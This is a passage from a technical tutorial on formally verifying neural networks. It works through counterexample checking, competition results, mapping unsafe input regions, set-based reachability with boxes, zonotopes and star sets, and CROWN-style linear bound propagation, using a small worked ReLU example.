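
This suggests that on ordinary networks a simple gradient attack finds nearly all the violations the best tools can find. It gives no information about violations that every tool missed.

SobolBox is stronger than its total of 355 suggests, because it entered only eleven sets and did poorly on one of them, safeNLP. On the other ten it found 152 violations, compared with α,β-CROWN's 165. It did better than SuperSimple on ACAS Xu and on SAT ReLU, whose networks encode logic puzzles and accept only inputs made up of zeros and ones. The limit of 20 seconds per problem may explain its poor result on safeNLP, since a full SobolBox search took more than a minute on ACAS Xu.

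### Checking the counterexample

A reported counterexample is easy to check. We confirm that the input lies within the original region, run the original network on it, and check whether the output lies in the original unsafe set. We should ignore the output that the tool reports, because the tool may have converted the network or rounded differently. The competition's organisers also ignore that output.

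Agate, a new entry in 2026, produced counterexamples that failed this check. It received 955 penalties and finished last with a score of zero. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid. On safeNLP, 662 properties are violated and Agate received 661 penalties, so it probably found nearly all the violations but wrote them out incorrectly.

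Rounding causes subtler failures. PGD often ends on the boundary of the region, as it did at x1 = 1. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so if the upper limit is 0.1, an attack that resets a value to this limit can return a point just outside the region. We can avoid this by rounding the limits inwards before the search. It also helps to continue the search for a few steps after the margin reaches zero, so that a small difference in the output cannot change the result.

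Earlier competitions dealt with rounding by allowing counterexamples to break the constraints by a small amount, so the rules could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's refutation of it. For example, if the unsafe set for the small network is y ≥ 2.00005, the property holds because y never exceeds 2 for allowed inputs. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output, the input (1, 0) counts as a counterexample. With the same tolerance on the inputs, so does (1.00005, 0), where y is 2.0001.

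In 2026 the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs. They run each submitted input in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sort the results into three groups. If the output meets the original conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" is wrong. If the output misses them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count as evidence against a tool that answered "holds". Any other counterexample is incorrect. In the example, (1, 0) falls into the second group and (1.00005, 0) is incorrect, so neither counts as evidence against the proof.

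Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases remain, because the reference program also rounds its results. For a deployed network, the most relevant check is to run the input on the same software and hardware that the network uses.

### How much of the region is unsafe

A confirmed counterexample proves that the network violates the property, but it does not show whether the network fails at a few isolated points or across half the region. The difference matters for decisions such as whether to retrain the network or keep it away from certain inputs.

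NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can compute the exact set of unsafe inputs for a small ReLU network. Within each activation pattern, these inputs form a polygon or its equivalent in more dimensions. In the running example, where y ≥ 1.5 is unsafe, the unsafe inputs are those with x1 ≥ 0.75 where both neurons are active, x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 where only the first is active, and x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5 where only the second is active. Together they cover 9/64 of the square, or about 14 percent. Larger networks usually have too many activation patterns for this.

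An option that takes less computation is to enclose the preimage of the unsafe set, which is the set of all inputs that lead to an unsafe output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) does this with an algorithm called INVPROP. Given a linear expression in the inputs, such as x1 or x1 + x2, INVPROP computes a lower bound on its value over all unsafe inputs. Each bound rules out part of the region, and several bounds together enclose the preimage. To tighten the bounds, INVPROP uses the assumption that the output is unsafe to narrow the range of every hidden neuron, and repeats this as long as the bounds improve.

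In the small network, every unsafe input has x1 ≥ 0.5. The strip from 0.5 to 1 covers a quarter of the square, and no convex enclosure can be smaller, because the points (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) are both unsafe. Cutting the square along x2 = 0 and enclosing each half separately can reduce the enclosed area to about 19 percent of the square, at best. Every input outside the strip is proved safe, so a designer could allow the network to operate wherever x1 is below 0.5. The enclosure does not show how much of the region inside it is unsafe.

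Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a network that steers a simple moving object. They computed a region containing all the states from which the object would hit an obstacle ten steps later. This region was about 1.5 times as large as the true set of states. The best earlier method took more than twice as long and produced a region about 4,000 times as large as the true set. INVPROP is also part of α,β-CROWN, where it speeds up ordinary proofs that no input can lead to an unsafe output.

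Sampling can map the unsafe inputs faster, but with a weaker guarantee. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi et al., 2024) introduces ε-ProVe, which draws n random points from the region and labels the region safe if all the points are safe, or unsafe if all are unsafe. If some are safe and others unsafe, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part, down to a minimum size set by ε.

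If less than a fraction R of a region were safe, the probability that n random points in it were all safe would be below Rⁿ. So when all n points are safe, we can say with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the region is safe. A map with many regions needs more samples per region, because all the labels have to be right at once. Marzari and colleagues draw 3,500 points per region, which gives 99.9 percent confidence that each of up to 10,000 regions labelled safe is at least 99.5 percent safe. The remaining 0.5 percent of a region can still contain counterexamples, whereas a region that a verifier has proved safe contains none.

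On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe estimated in 0.4 seconds that 78.5 percent of the region was safe. An exact count took nearly four hours and gave 79.1 percent. For property 2 on one of the ACAS Xu networks, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds and gave 97.5 percent, while a million plain random samples took 0.6 seconds and gave 99.25 percent. Plain sampling is better if we only need the percentage. ε-ProVe also shows where the safe regions are, and INVPROP is preferable when we need a guarantee that the safe part contains no violations.

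### When the search finds nothing

Failed attacks do not prove that there is no counterexample, and neither do passed random tests. Ten restarts almost always find a counterexample for y ≥ 1.5 in the small network, but we know this only because we worked out that the attack fails from a quarter of the starting points.

If an attack fails from 300 random starting points, we can be 95 percent confident that it succeeds from fewer than 1 percent of possible starting points. There may still be a counterexample that the attack reaches from very few starting points or from none. All 88 counterexamples that BaB-Attack found were in regions where two gradient attacks had already failed with 500 restarts each.

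BoxRL-NNV answers "holds" when its search finds no counterexample, and this can produce false answers. In the test on 50 ACAS Xu problems, it answered "holds" 20 times. Two of these answers concerned property 2, on networks used after a strong turn advisory. Katz and colleagues had found violations of this property on 35 of the 36 networks used after a turn advisory, so at least one of the two answers is false.

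## Enclosing all outputs by propagating sets layer by layer

If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier can try to prove that there is none. Reachability methods do this by sending a whole set of inputs through the network instead of one input at a time. They start with the input region, compute a set that contains everything the first layer can output, pass that set to the second layer, and repeat this through the last layer. Then they compare the final set with the unsafe set.

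The exact set of outputs often becomes too complicated to store after a few layers, so most methods compute an enclosure instead. At each layer, the enclosure must contain every value the layer could produce from the set it receives. This is a form of abstract interpretation, which computer scientists first developed to analyse ordinary programs. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 with their tool AI2. Researchers have since tried many kinds of sets. Each kind needs one rule for the affine map Wh + b and another for the activation function.

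### Boxes

A box stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For the affine map, we separate the weights into a matrix W⁺ that holds the positive ones and a matrix W⁻ that holds the negative ones:

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the small network, let r1 = ReLU(z1) and r2 = ReLU(z2), so that y = r1 + r2. The box rules are the interval arithmetic we used earlier, which put z1 and z2 in [−2, 2] and r1 and r2 in [0, 2], and so gave the loose range [0, 4] for y.

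The loss occurs because a box stores the range of each neuron separately and does not record that both neurons depend on x1 and x2. The possible pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond in which |z1| + |z2| is at most 2. The box is a square with twice the area, and its corner (2, 2) produces the false output y = 4. The ReLU step does not cause the loss, since r1 and r2 each take every value from 0 to 2.

Boxes can therefore be loose even where the network is linear. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, both neurons are always active and y = 2·x1, which lies between 1 and 2. The box method still gives a range from 0.5 to 2.5.

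The advantage of boxes is speed. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024), propagating a box takes about two operations for each operation of the network, one for each bound.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of what the neurons have in common. It writes each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols ε1 to εm, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1:

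hᵢ = βᵢ + αᵢ₁ε1 + … + αᵢₘεm

All neurons in a layer use the same symbols, so the weights record how their values vary together. The affine rule is exact. It multiplies the centres and the weights by W and adds b to the centres. The range of a value extends in each direction from its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

In the small network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. These two formulas describe the diamond exactly.

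The ReLU rule depends on the bounds l and u of the pre-activation. If l is at least 0, the value stays as it is, and if u is at most 0, it becomes 0. A neuron is unstable if l is negative and u is positive. Its graph then has a bend, which no zonotope can follow, so the rule encloses the graph in a parallelogram and adds a new symbol for the uncertainty:

ReLU(z) → λz + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2

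For l = −2 and u = 2, both λ and μ are 0.5, so the rule encloses ReLU(z) by 0.5z + 0.5 ± 0.5. Adding the two neurons gives

y = 0.5(z1 + z2) + 1 ± 1 = x1 + 1 ± 1,

which puts y in [−1, 3].

The upper bound is better than the box's 4 because the zonotope preserves the relation z1 + z2 = 2·x1. The lower bound is worse than the box's 0 because the bottom edge of the parallelogram, 0.5z, is negative when z is. Only the zonotope can be used to prove that y never reaches 3.5, and only the box to prove that y never falls to −0.5. Both sets contain every output, so their overlap, [0, 3], does too. For this reason, PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA, computes a box alongside its other sets by default.

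Zonotopes are especially useful when a property compares outputs. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the property is y0 ≤ y1, with

y0 = 3ε0 + 2ε1 − 2 and y1 = ε0 + 2ε1.

The property holds because y0 − y1 = 2ε0 − 2 is never above 0. The separate ranges, [−7, 3] for y0 and [−3, 3] for y1, are not enough to prove it. PyRAT computes such differences by adding a final layer to the network.

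Each operation on a zonotope takes time at least proportional to the number of neurons times the number of symbols, and every unstable neuron adds a symbol. In large networks, PyRAT can merge symbols to limit their number, which makes the set somewhat looser but keeps it sound.

### Star sets

A star set also writes values as a centre plus weighted variables, but the variables have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of filling a box:

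h = c + Vα for all α with Cα ≤ d

The affine rule changes only c and V. Cutting a star along a flat boundary, such as z1 = 0, adds one inequality to the list. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues brought star sets to this field from research on large linear systems in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their earlier method described polytopes, which are flat-sided sets, directly by their sides, which makes affine maps slow to compute in high dimensions.

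We can apply ReLU exactly by cutting stars. If a neuron's pre-activation takes both signs within a star, we cut the star where the pre-activation is zero, leave the positive part unchanged, and set the neuron's value to 0 in the other part. For the small network, we start with one star whose variables are x1 and x2. The first neuron cuts it along one diagonal of the input square and the second neuron along the other, which leaves four stars, one for each activation pattern. These match the four cases we worked out by hand earlier, and together they give the exact output range, [0, 2].

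To check the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5, we add this inequality to each star and use a linear-programming solver to find out whether any point satisfies all the constraints. None does, so the property holds. If the unsafe set is y ≥ 1.5 instead, three of the stars have solutions. The variables still represent the original inputs, so every solution is a counterexample. NNV computes its exact sets of unsafe inputs this way.

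The exact method can be very slow because each unstable neuron can double the number of stars, although many combinations of active and inactive neurons never occur. In one test on an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons, Tran and colleagues got only 421 stars, 60 of which reached the unsafe set. But on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 140 neurons, the method ran out of memory when each pixel could change by more than 0.0058. More inputs can probably produce more of these combinations.

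### Using one star instead of many

To avoid splitting, we can keep a single star and enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle. This adds a variable r for the neuron's output and three inequalities:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) points out that the triangle is the tightest convex enclosure of the ReLU graph between l and u. In the small network, the third inequality is r ≤ 0.5z + 1, so y is at most x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The first inequality keeps y at or above 0. The result, [0, 3], is still too wide because each triangle bounds its neuron separately. At the input (1, 0), for example, the triangles allow both neurons to output 1.5, but in the network each outputs 1.

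Finding the bounds l and u is harder for a star than for a zonotope. The verifier can't always find them by adding up weights, so it may have to solve two linear programs for each neuron, and these programs grow as the star passes through more layers.

Tran and colleagues compared these methods on 17 ACAS Xu problems in which the property holds:

| Method | Problems proved | Time per proof | Processor cores |
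|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 5 | about 0.1 seconds or less | 1 |
| Single star | 14 | 5 to 14 seconds | 1 |
| Exact stars | 17 | 6 seconds to 25 minutes | 90 |

Zonotopes proved five of the problems, including the one that took the exact method 25 minutes, which they proved in 0.07 seconds. That problem concerned property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. A loose enclosure of the outputs is enough if the outputs stay well away from the unsafe set, so it makes sense to try one first.

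PyRAT can enclose ReLU in the same triangle by adding the inequalities r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z to a zonotope. Lemesle and colleagues call the result a constrained zonotope. Instead of solving a linear program for each bound, PyRAT subtracts multiples of quantities that it knows are never negative. In the small network r1 and r2 are never negative, so for any k ≥ 0,

y ≥ y − k(r1 + r2).

Any lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore also a lower bound on y. Applying the zonotope formula to the right-hand side gives −1 for k = 0, −0.5 for k = 0.5, and 0 for k = 1, where all the terms cancel. PyRAT searches for good multiples with gradient steps and can stop at any time, because every multiple it tries gives a valid bound. A linear-programming solver often doesn't guarantee a valid bound, since it may round its answer in the wrong direction.

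### Mixing coarse and exact sets

nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, avoids many splits by checking whether a coarse set already settles a star. Take the small network with the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5. After the first neuron there are two stars:

- Where z1 ≤ 0, r1 is 0 and r2 is at most 2, so y cannot reach 2.5. This star needs no further work.
- Where z1 ≥ 0, the triangle for the second neuron allows y to be as high as 3. We have to split this star again, and both parts turn out to have y at most 2.

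The proof needs three final stars instead of four. In a deep network the reduction can be much greater, because dropping a star early removes all the splits that would have followed from it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists zonotopes and simple linear bounds among nnenum's coarser methods.

The order in which a verifier processes the stars also affects its speed and memory use. In *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) compared two orders on 180 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Taking all stars through one layer before starting the next solved about 90 problems. Following one star to the output before returning to the others solved about 120, mainly because it found violations sooner. This order also needs less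 memory. After further improvements, their program solved all 180 on a laptop.

NNV combines the methods by starting with a loose set for the whole network and repeating the analysis with tighter ones. If its initial search finds no counterexample, it usually begins with a looser version of the single star, whose looseness is adjustable. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) calls this a relaxed star. If the relaxed star fails, NNV computes the tighter single star, first using a zonotope to find neurons that are certainly stable so that it has fewer linear programs to solve. If that also fails, NNV uses the exact method where the network allows it.

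The exact method works only for activation functions made of straight pieces. Antal and colleagues extended it from ReLU to several others, including the unit step and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to 0. A verifier has to approximate curved functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the symbols, such as ε1² or ε1ε2, so its boundary can curve and the set need not be convex. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) use these sets and replace each activation function with a quadratic formula plus an interval that covers the error. The affine rule is again exact.

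For example, the sigmoid's graph curves between z = 0 and z = 2, so any straight band that contains it must be at least 0.041 high. A band 0.012 high is enough if it follows the quadratic that matches the graph's value, slope and curvature at z = 1.

A quadratic can also help with ReLU. For an unstable neuron with bounds −2 and 2, one of the formulas that Kochdumper and colleagues propose is (z + 2)²/8. ReLU lies on or below this curve, by at most 0.5, so the enclosure is

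ReLU(z) → 0.125z² + 0.5z + 0.25 ± 0.25.

Adding the two neurons gives

y = 0.25(x1² + x2²) + x1 + 0.5 ± 0.5,

whose range is [−0.75, 2.5]. This has the best upper bound of the approximate sets but still does not prove that y stays below 2.5, because it touches the unsafe set at exactly that value. Finding the exact range of such a formula is too slow for large networks, so Kochdumper and colleagues use a quick estimate that treats x1 and x1² as if they were independent. Here the estimate is [−1, 2.5].

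The main drawback is that the number of terms grows quickly. A quadratic layer turns h terms into as many as h + h(h + 1)/2, not counting those for the approximation error. Five inputs therefore lead to 20 terms after one layer and up to 230 after two. On the ACAS Xu networks, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratics only in the first two layers and straight-line approximations in the other four. By also splitting the input region, they proved five test problems in 0.16 to 0.43 seconds each, but nnenum was faster on four of them.

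They use polynomial zonotopes mainly for closed-loop verification. A polynomial zonotope can describe the system's state and the network's output with the same symbols, which preserves the connection between them. Losing that connection would make the sets grow much faster over many time steps. Polynomial zonotopes can also follow the curved sets that nonlinear physics produces.

### Choosing a set

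The next table compares the results for the small network and the main costs.

| Set | Range found for y | Work in each layer | What an unstable neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | [0, 4] | about twice that of running the layer | nothing |
| Zonotope | [−1, 3] | grows with the number of symbols | one symbol |
| Single star | [0, 3] | up to two linear programs per neuron | one variable and three inequalities |
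| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.75, 2.5] | grows with the number of terms | an error term, plus many products in a quadratic layer |
| Exact stars | [0, 2] | linear programs for every star | up to twice as many stars |

For a large network, I would start with boxes and zonotopes, which need only matrix arithmetic and so run well on graphics processors. Single stars require solving linear programs, which is worthwhile on networks of moderate size when a zonotope almost proves the property. Exact stars suit small networks with few inputs, especially when we want to find all the unsafe inputs. Polynomial zonotopes are most useful for curved activation functions and for controllers.

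The tools in the 2026 competition roughly follow this pattern, according to the descriptions Ladner and colleagues collected from the teams. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotopes and splits the problem when they are too loose. Because zonotopes record shared symbols, PyRAT could also handle the competition's new properties that compare several networks. NNV, which finished fifth, works through its series of stars. For networks too large for stars, it has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

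CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came sixth. In this competition it used ordinary zonotopes and processed many of them at once on a graphics processor. For the 2026 contest on closed-loop systems, it used polynomial zonotopes instead (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). CORA can also adjust how closely it approximates each neuron. Ladner and Althoff developed this feature in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis* because straight-line approximations were often too loose and curved ones too slow in deep networks.

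nnenum came eleventh, but it entered only 12 of the 24 problem sets in the main track, and every set counts equally towards the score. It runs on ordinary processors and still uses stars as its core method. Vibecheck, the runner-up, also comes from Stony Brook. It combines zonotopes and stars with several other techniques, including linear inequalities traced back to the input, which are the basis of α,β-CROWN.

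## Propagating linear bounds through the network

Zonotopes and stars move forward through a network and usually become more complicated with every layer. Linear bound propagation instead starts at the output and works back layer by layer to find two linear functions of the input that bound the output from below and above. It needs no linear-programming solver. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2026, as in 2025, computed such bounds on graphics processors and split the problem where the bounds were too loose.

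### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

The method begins with the triangle that star sets use for an unstable neuron r = ReLU(z) with pre-activation bounds l and u:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality keeps points on or below the chord, the straight line between the two ends of the graph, which rises from 0 to u over a distance of u − l. The graph bends upwards, so it never goes above the chord. The triangle's corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), all lie on the graph, so no convex set that contains the graph can be smaller.

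Linear bound propagation can use only one line on each side. The chord is the upper line. For the lower line, we can use

r ≥ αz, with any slope α from 0 to 1.

This inequality holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Stable neurons don't need these lines because their output is exactly z or exactly 0.

### Substituting backwards from the output

To find a lower bound on an output or a margin, we proceed as follows:

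1. Write the quantity as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output r with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if its coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each pre-activation with the affine map Wh + b that produces it, and collect the coefficients.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Set each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative.

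The sign matters in step 2 because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For an upper bound, we swap the lines in step 2 and the limits in step 5. Step 3 introduces no error, and it lets terms from different neurons cancel, which boxes cannot do. Step 5 has a closed formula. If the box has centre c and extends ε in each direction, the minimum of a·x + b is

a·c + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

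*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this procedure under the name CROWN. DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of substitution.

In the small network, the chord is r ≤ 0.5z + 1 for each neuron. Both coefficients in y = r1 + r2 are positive, so an upper bound uses both chords:

y ≤ 0.5(z1 + z2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

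This matches the upper bound from a single star, so it does not exclude the unsafe set y ≥ 2.5 either. At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the bound is 3 but the network outputs 2, because each chord is 0.5 too high. At (1, 1), the first chord is exact, but the second pre-activation is 0, where the chord is 1 too high. Moving along the edge x1 = 1 shifts the error from one neuron to the other without reducing the total.

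### Tuning the slopes

For a lower bound on y, we use the lower lines. If both neurons have the same slope α,

y ≥ α(z1 + z2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

| Slope α | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 |

The last bound is exact. The middle row matches the zonotope result because a zonotope's lower line must be parallel to the chord, which has slope 0.5 here.

CROWN sets α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the graph, and that area is (1 − α)u²/2 + αl²/2. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test images to compare this rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines. For a CIFAR-10 photo classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, the largest change per pixel that CROWN could prove harmless was on average 26 percent larger than with Fast-Lin. But a small area for each neuron doesn't guarantee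 a good bound on the output. In the small network, u and |l| are both 2, so the rule sets α to 1 and gives −2, the worst bound in the table.

The best slope also depends on the quantity being bounded. Suppose a property requires y to be at least x1. Substituting the lower lines into y − x1 gives the lower bound (2α − 1)x1, which is at least −|2α − 1|. Setting α = 0.5 therefore proves the property, while α = 0 and α = 1 only give a lower bound of −1.

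α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes to suit the property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed giving every unstable neuron its own slope and improving all the slopes together by gradient steps. If L(x, α) is the linear function that backward substitution produces, the aim is to find

the maximum over α of the minimum over x in X of L(x, α).

The update resembles projected gradient descent, but it moves the slopes uphill instead of moving the input downhill:

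α ← Π(α + η·∇B(α))

Here B(α) is the current lower bound, η is the step size, and Π brings any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. In the small network, B(α) = −2α has gradient −2. If we start at α = 1 with η = 0.1, α falls by 0.2 per step and reaches 0 after five steps, which raises the bound from −2 to 0.

Every slope tried gives a valid bound, so a bad step can loosen the bound but cannot make it false. The verifier can stop as soon as the bound proves the property. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes that each step requires another full backward pass. It treats DeepPoly as the special case with no steps and a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron.

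### Bounds for the hidden neurons

We need l and u for a neuron before we can draw its lines. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives l and u exactly. For a neuron in a later layer, we can treat its pre-activation as an output and trace it back to the input, using the lines already computed for earlier layers.

Loose bounds on hidden neurons make the triangles taller and the bounds in later layers looser. For example, we can add a third neuron, w = ReLU(y − 2.5), to the small network. Since y never exceeds 2, w is always 0. The next table shows the bounds on w that backward substitution can prove from different bounds on y.

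| Bounds on y | Range of the new pre-activation | Upper bound on w |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 4], from boxes | −2.5 to 1.5 | 1.125 |
| [0, 3], from linear bounds | −2.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0, 2], exact | −2.5 to −0.5 | 0 |

With exact bounds, we know that the neuron is always inactive, and it adds no error.

Computing bounds for the hidden neurons takes most of the time. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give the total running time as O(m²n³), because each layer's bounds have to be propagated back through all the earlier layers. Even so, CROWN certified a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

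α-CROWN can tune the slopes for the hidden bounds as well as those for the final bound. This gives it an advantage over solving a linear program for the output. If the hidden bounds are fixed, the best slopes lead to exactly the same result as a linear program with the full triangles, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The reason is that a linear program proves its bound by adding up weighted constraints. Giving r ≥ z the weight α and r ≥ 0 the weight 1 − α produces r ≥ αz, which is the lower line.

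α-CROWN also tunes the hidden bounds, which shrinks the triangles, so it can give tighter bounds than a linear program whose triangles stay fixed. We could pass the improved bounds to a linear program, but *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that linear programs took much longer than bound propagation on CIFAR-10 networks.

### Running on graphics processors

Backward substitution consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can run in parallel, as they do when training networks. Linear-programming solvers are much harder to run in parallel. Backward substitution's advantage grows when a verifier splits a problem into many parts, because the verifier can stack their coefficients and process them in one batch. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that one graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at a time.

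α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, whose name refers to linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis. The library breaks a network down into simple operations, looks up the upper and lower lines for each one, and combines them automatically. It supports convolutions, pooling, skip connections, recurrent networks and Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

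SuperSimple uses the same library to try CROWN and then α-CROWN. Without splitting, it proved 544 properties in the main track of the 2026 competition, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. The bounds alone can probably prove more than 544, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and settled nothing in several problem sets.

### Lines for other functions

The same procedure works for any function that we can enclose between two lines. The graphs of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) bend upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three cases:

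- If z is always positive, the chord lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it.
- If z is always negative, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it.
- If z can have either sign, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at a point where z is positive. The lower line starts at the right end and touches the curve where z is negative. A binary search finds these points, and if a point falls outside the range, the chord replaces the line.

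In their tests, bounding such networks took only about 20 percent longer than bounding ReLU networks.

A product of two variables needs a flat surface instead of a line on each side. If p lies in [a, b] and q lies in [c, d], then p − a, b − p and q − c are never negative. Multiplying out (p − a)(q − c) ≥ 0 and (b − p)(q − c) ≥ 0 gives

cp + aq − ac ≤ pq ≤ cp + bq − bc.

These bounds can be loose. If p and q both lie between −1 and 1, the bounds at p = q = 0 allow pq to be anything from −1 to 1, although the product there is 0.

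Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. We can bound the exponentials, the sum, the reciprocal and the final product one after another, but each nonlinear step adds error. Attention layers typically contain both products and a softmax, which makes transformers difficult to bound tightly.

A library of simple operations cannot fully capture how several variables interact. *Closing the Loop* adds linear bounds for multivariable functions as a whole, mainly to describe the motion of a controlled system.

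### The convex relaxation barrier

Tuning the slopes cannot reduce the small network's upper bound below 3, because that bound uses only the chords, which have no adjustable slope. Even the full triangles allow y = 3 at (1, 0).

Salman and colleagues call this kind of limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that encloses each neuron's activation separately in a convex set. The triangle is the smallest such set for a ReLU, so boxes, ordinary zonotopes, linear bounds and single stars can at best match the result of using the triangle for every neuron. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to methods that work with the dual problem, which searches for the best proof of a bound instead of the worst point in the relaxation.

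They then measured how far this limit is from the exact answer. To get the best possible result, they used linear programs to compute the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, and then the final margins. They ran this on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments used more than 22 years of processor time. For comparison, they ran a fast bound with fixed slopes, a PGD attack, and an exact solver based on integer programming with a one-hour time limit.

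The table gives some of their results for classifiers of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The first percentage is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after the attack. The other three are the shares for which a method could not rule out a misclassification.

| Training | Largest change per pixel | Errors found by attack | Not ruled out by exact solver | Not ruled out by best triangle bound | Not ruled out by fast bound |
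|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.9% | 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For provable robustness | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, switching from the fast bound to the best triangle bound proves the property for about another 10 percent of the images. The exact solver proves it for at least 27 percent more. No method limited by the barrier can prove it for those images without splitting the problem.

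A second experiment compared the largest change per pixel that each method could prove harmless with the smallest change at which the attack succeeded. For digit classifiers trained normally or against attacks, the provable change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The experiment used only ten images from each dataset, and part of the gap may exist because the attacks missed smaller violations.

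The barrier matters much less for the network in the last row, which was trained to satisfy a fast bound. If we can choose how to train the network, training it for verification may be easier than developing a tighter relaxation.

### Bounding several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that involve several neurons at once. In the small network, adding the two chords gives

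(r1 − 0.5·z1) + (r2 − 0.5·z2) ≤ 2.

To find out whether a smaller number would do on the right, we can work out the left-hand side for each activation pattern:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Left-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 |
| active | inactive | x2 |
| inactive | active | −x2 |
| inactive | inactive | −x1 |

None of these can exceed 1, so we can replace the 2 with 1. The bound on the output becomes y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact and proves that y never reaches 2.5.

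Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, consider sums and differences of such terms for groups of neurons. The number of possible inequalities grows quickly with group size, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore choose only two or three neurons from a single layer, based on an estimate of how strongly the output range depends on whether each neuron is active or inactive. They then tighten each inequality much as in the table above, by bounding every activation pattern and keeping the loosest result.

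They tested the method in Marabou, a verifier that also splits problems into cases, on 344 robustness problems about digit classifiers. The three versions differed only in how they computed the first set of bounds. Each problem had a time limit of 235 minutes.

| First set of bounds | Problems solved | Average time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 seconds |
| Joint bounds for a few neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
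| Joint bounds for nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

Adding joint bounds for nearly all neurons usually took so long that it did more harm than good. The exception was a network with products and a softmax, where this version solved all 36 problems, compared with 29 for the partial version and 10 for DeepPoly. This is consistent with separate bounds being loose for those operations. DeepPoly alone was fastest on many easy problems, so it makes sense to try it before adding any joint bounds.

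### Using a neuron's separate inputs

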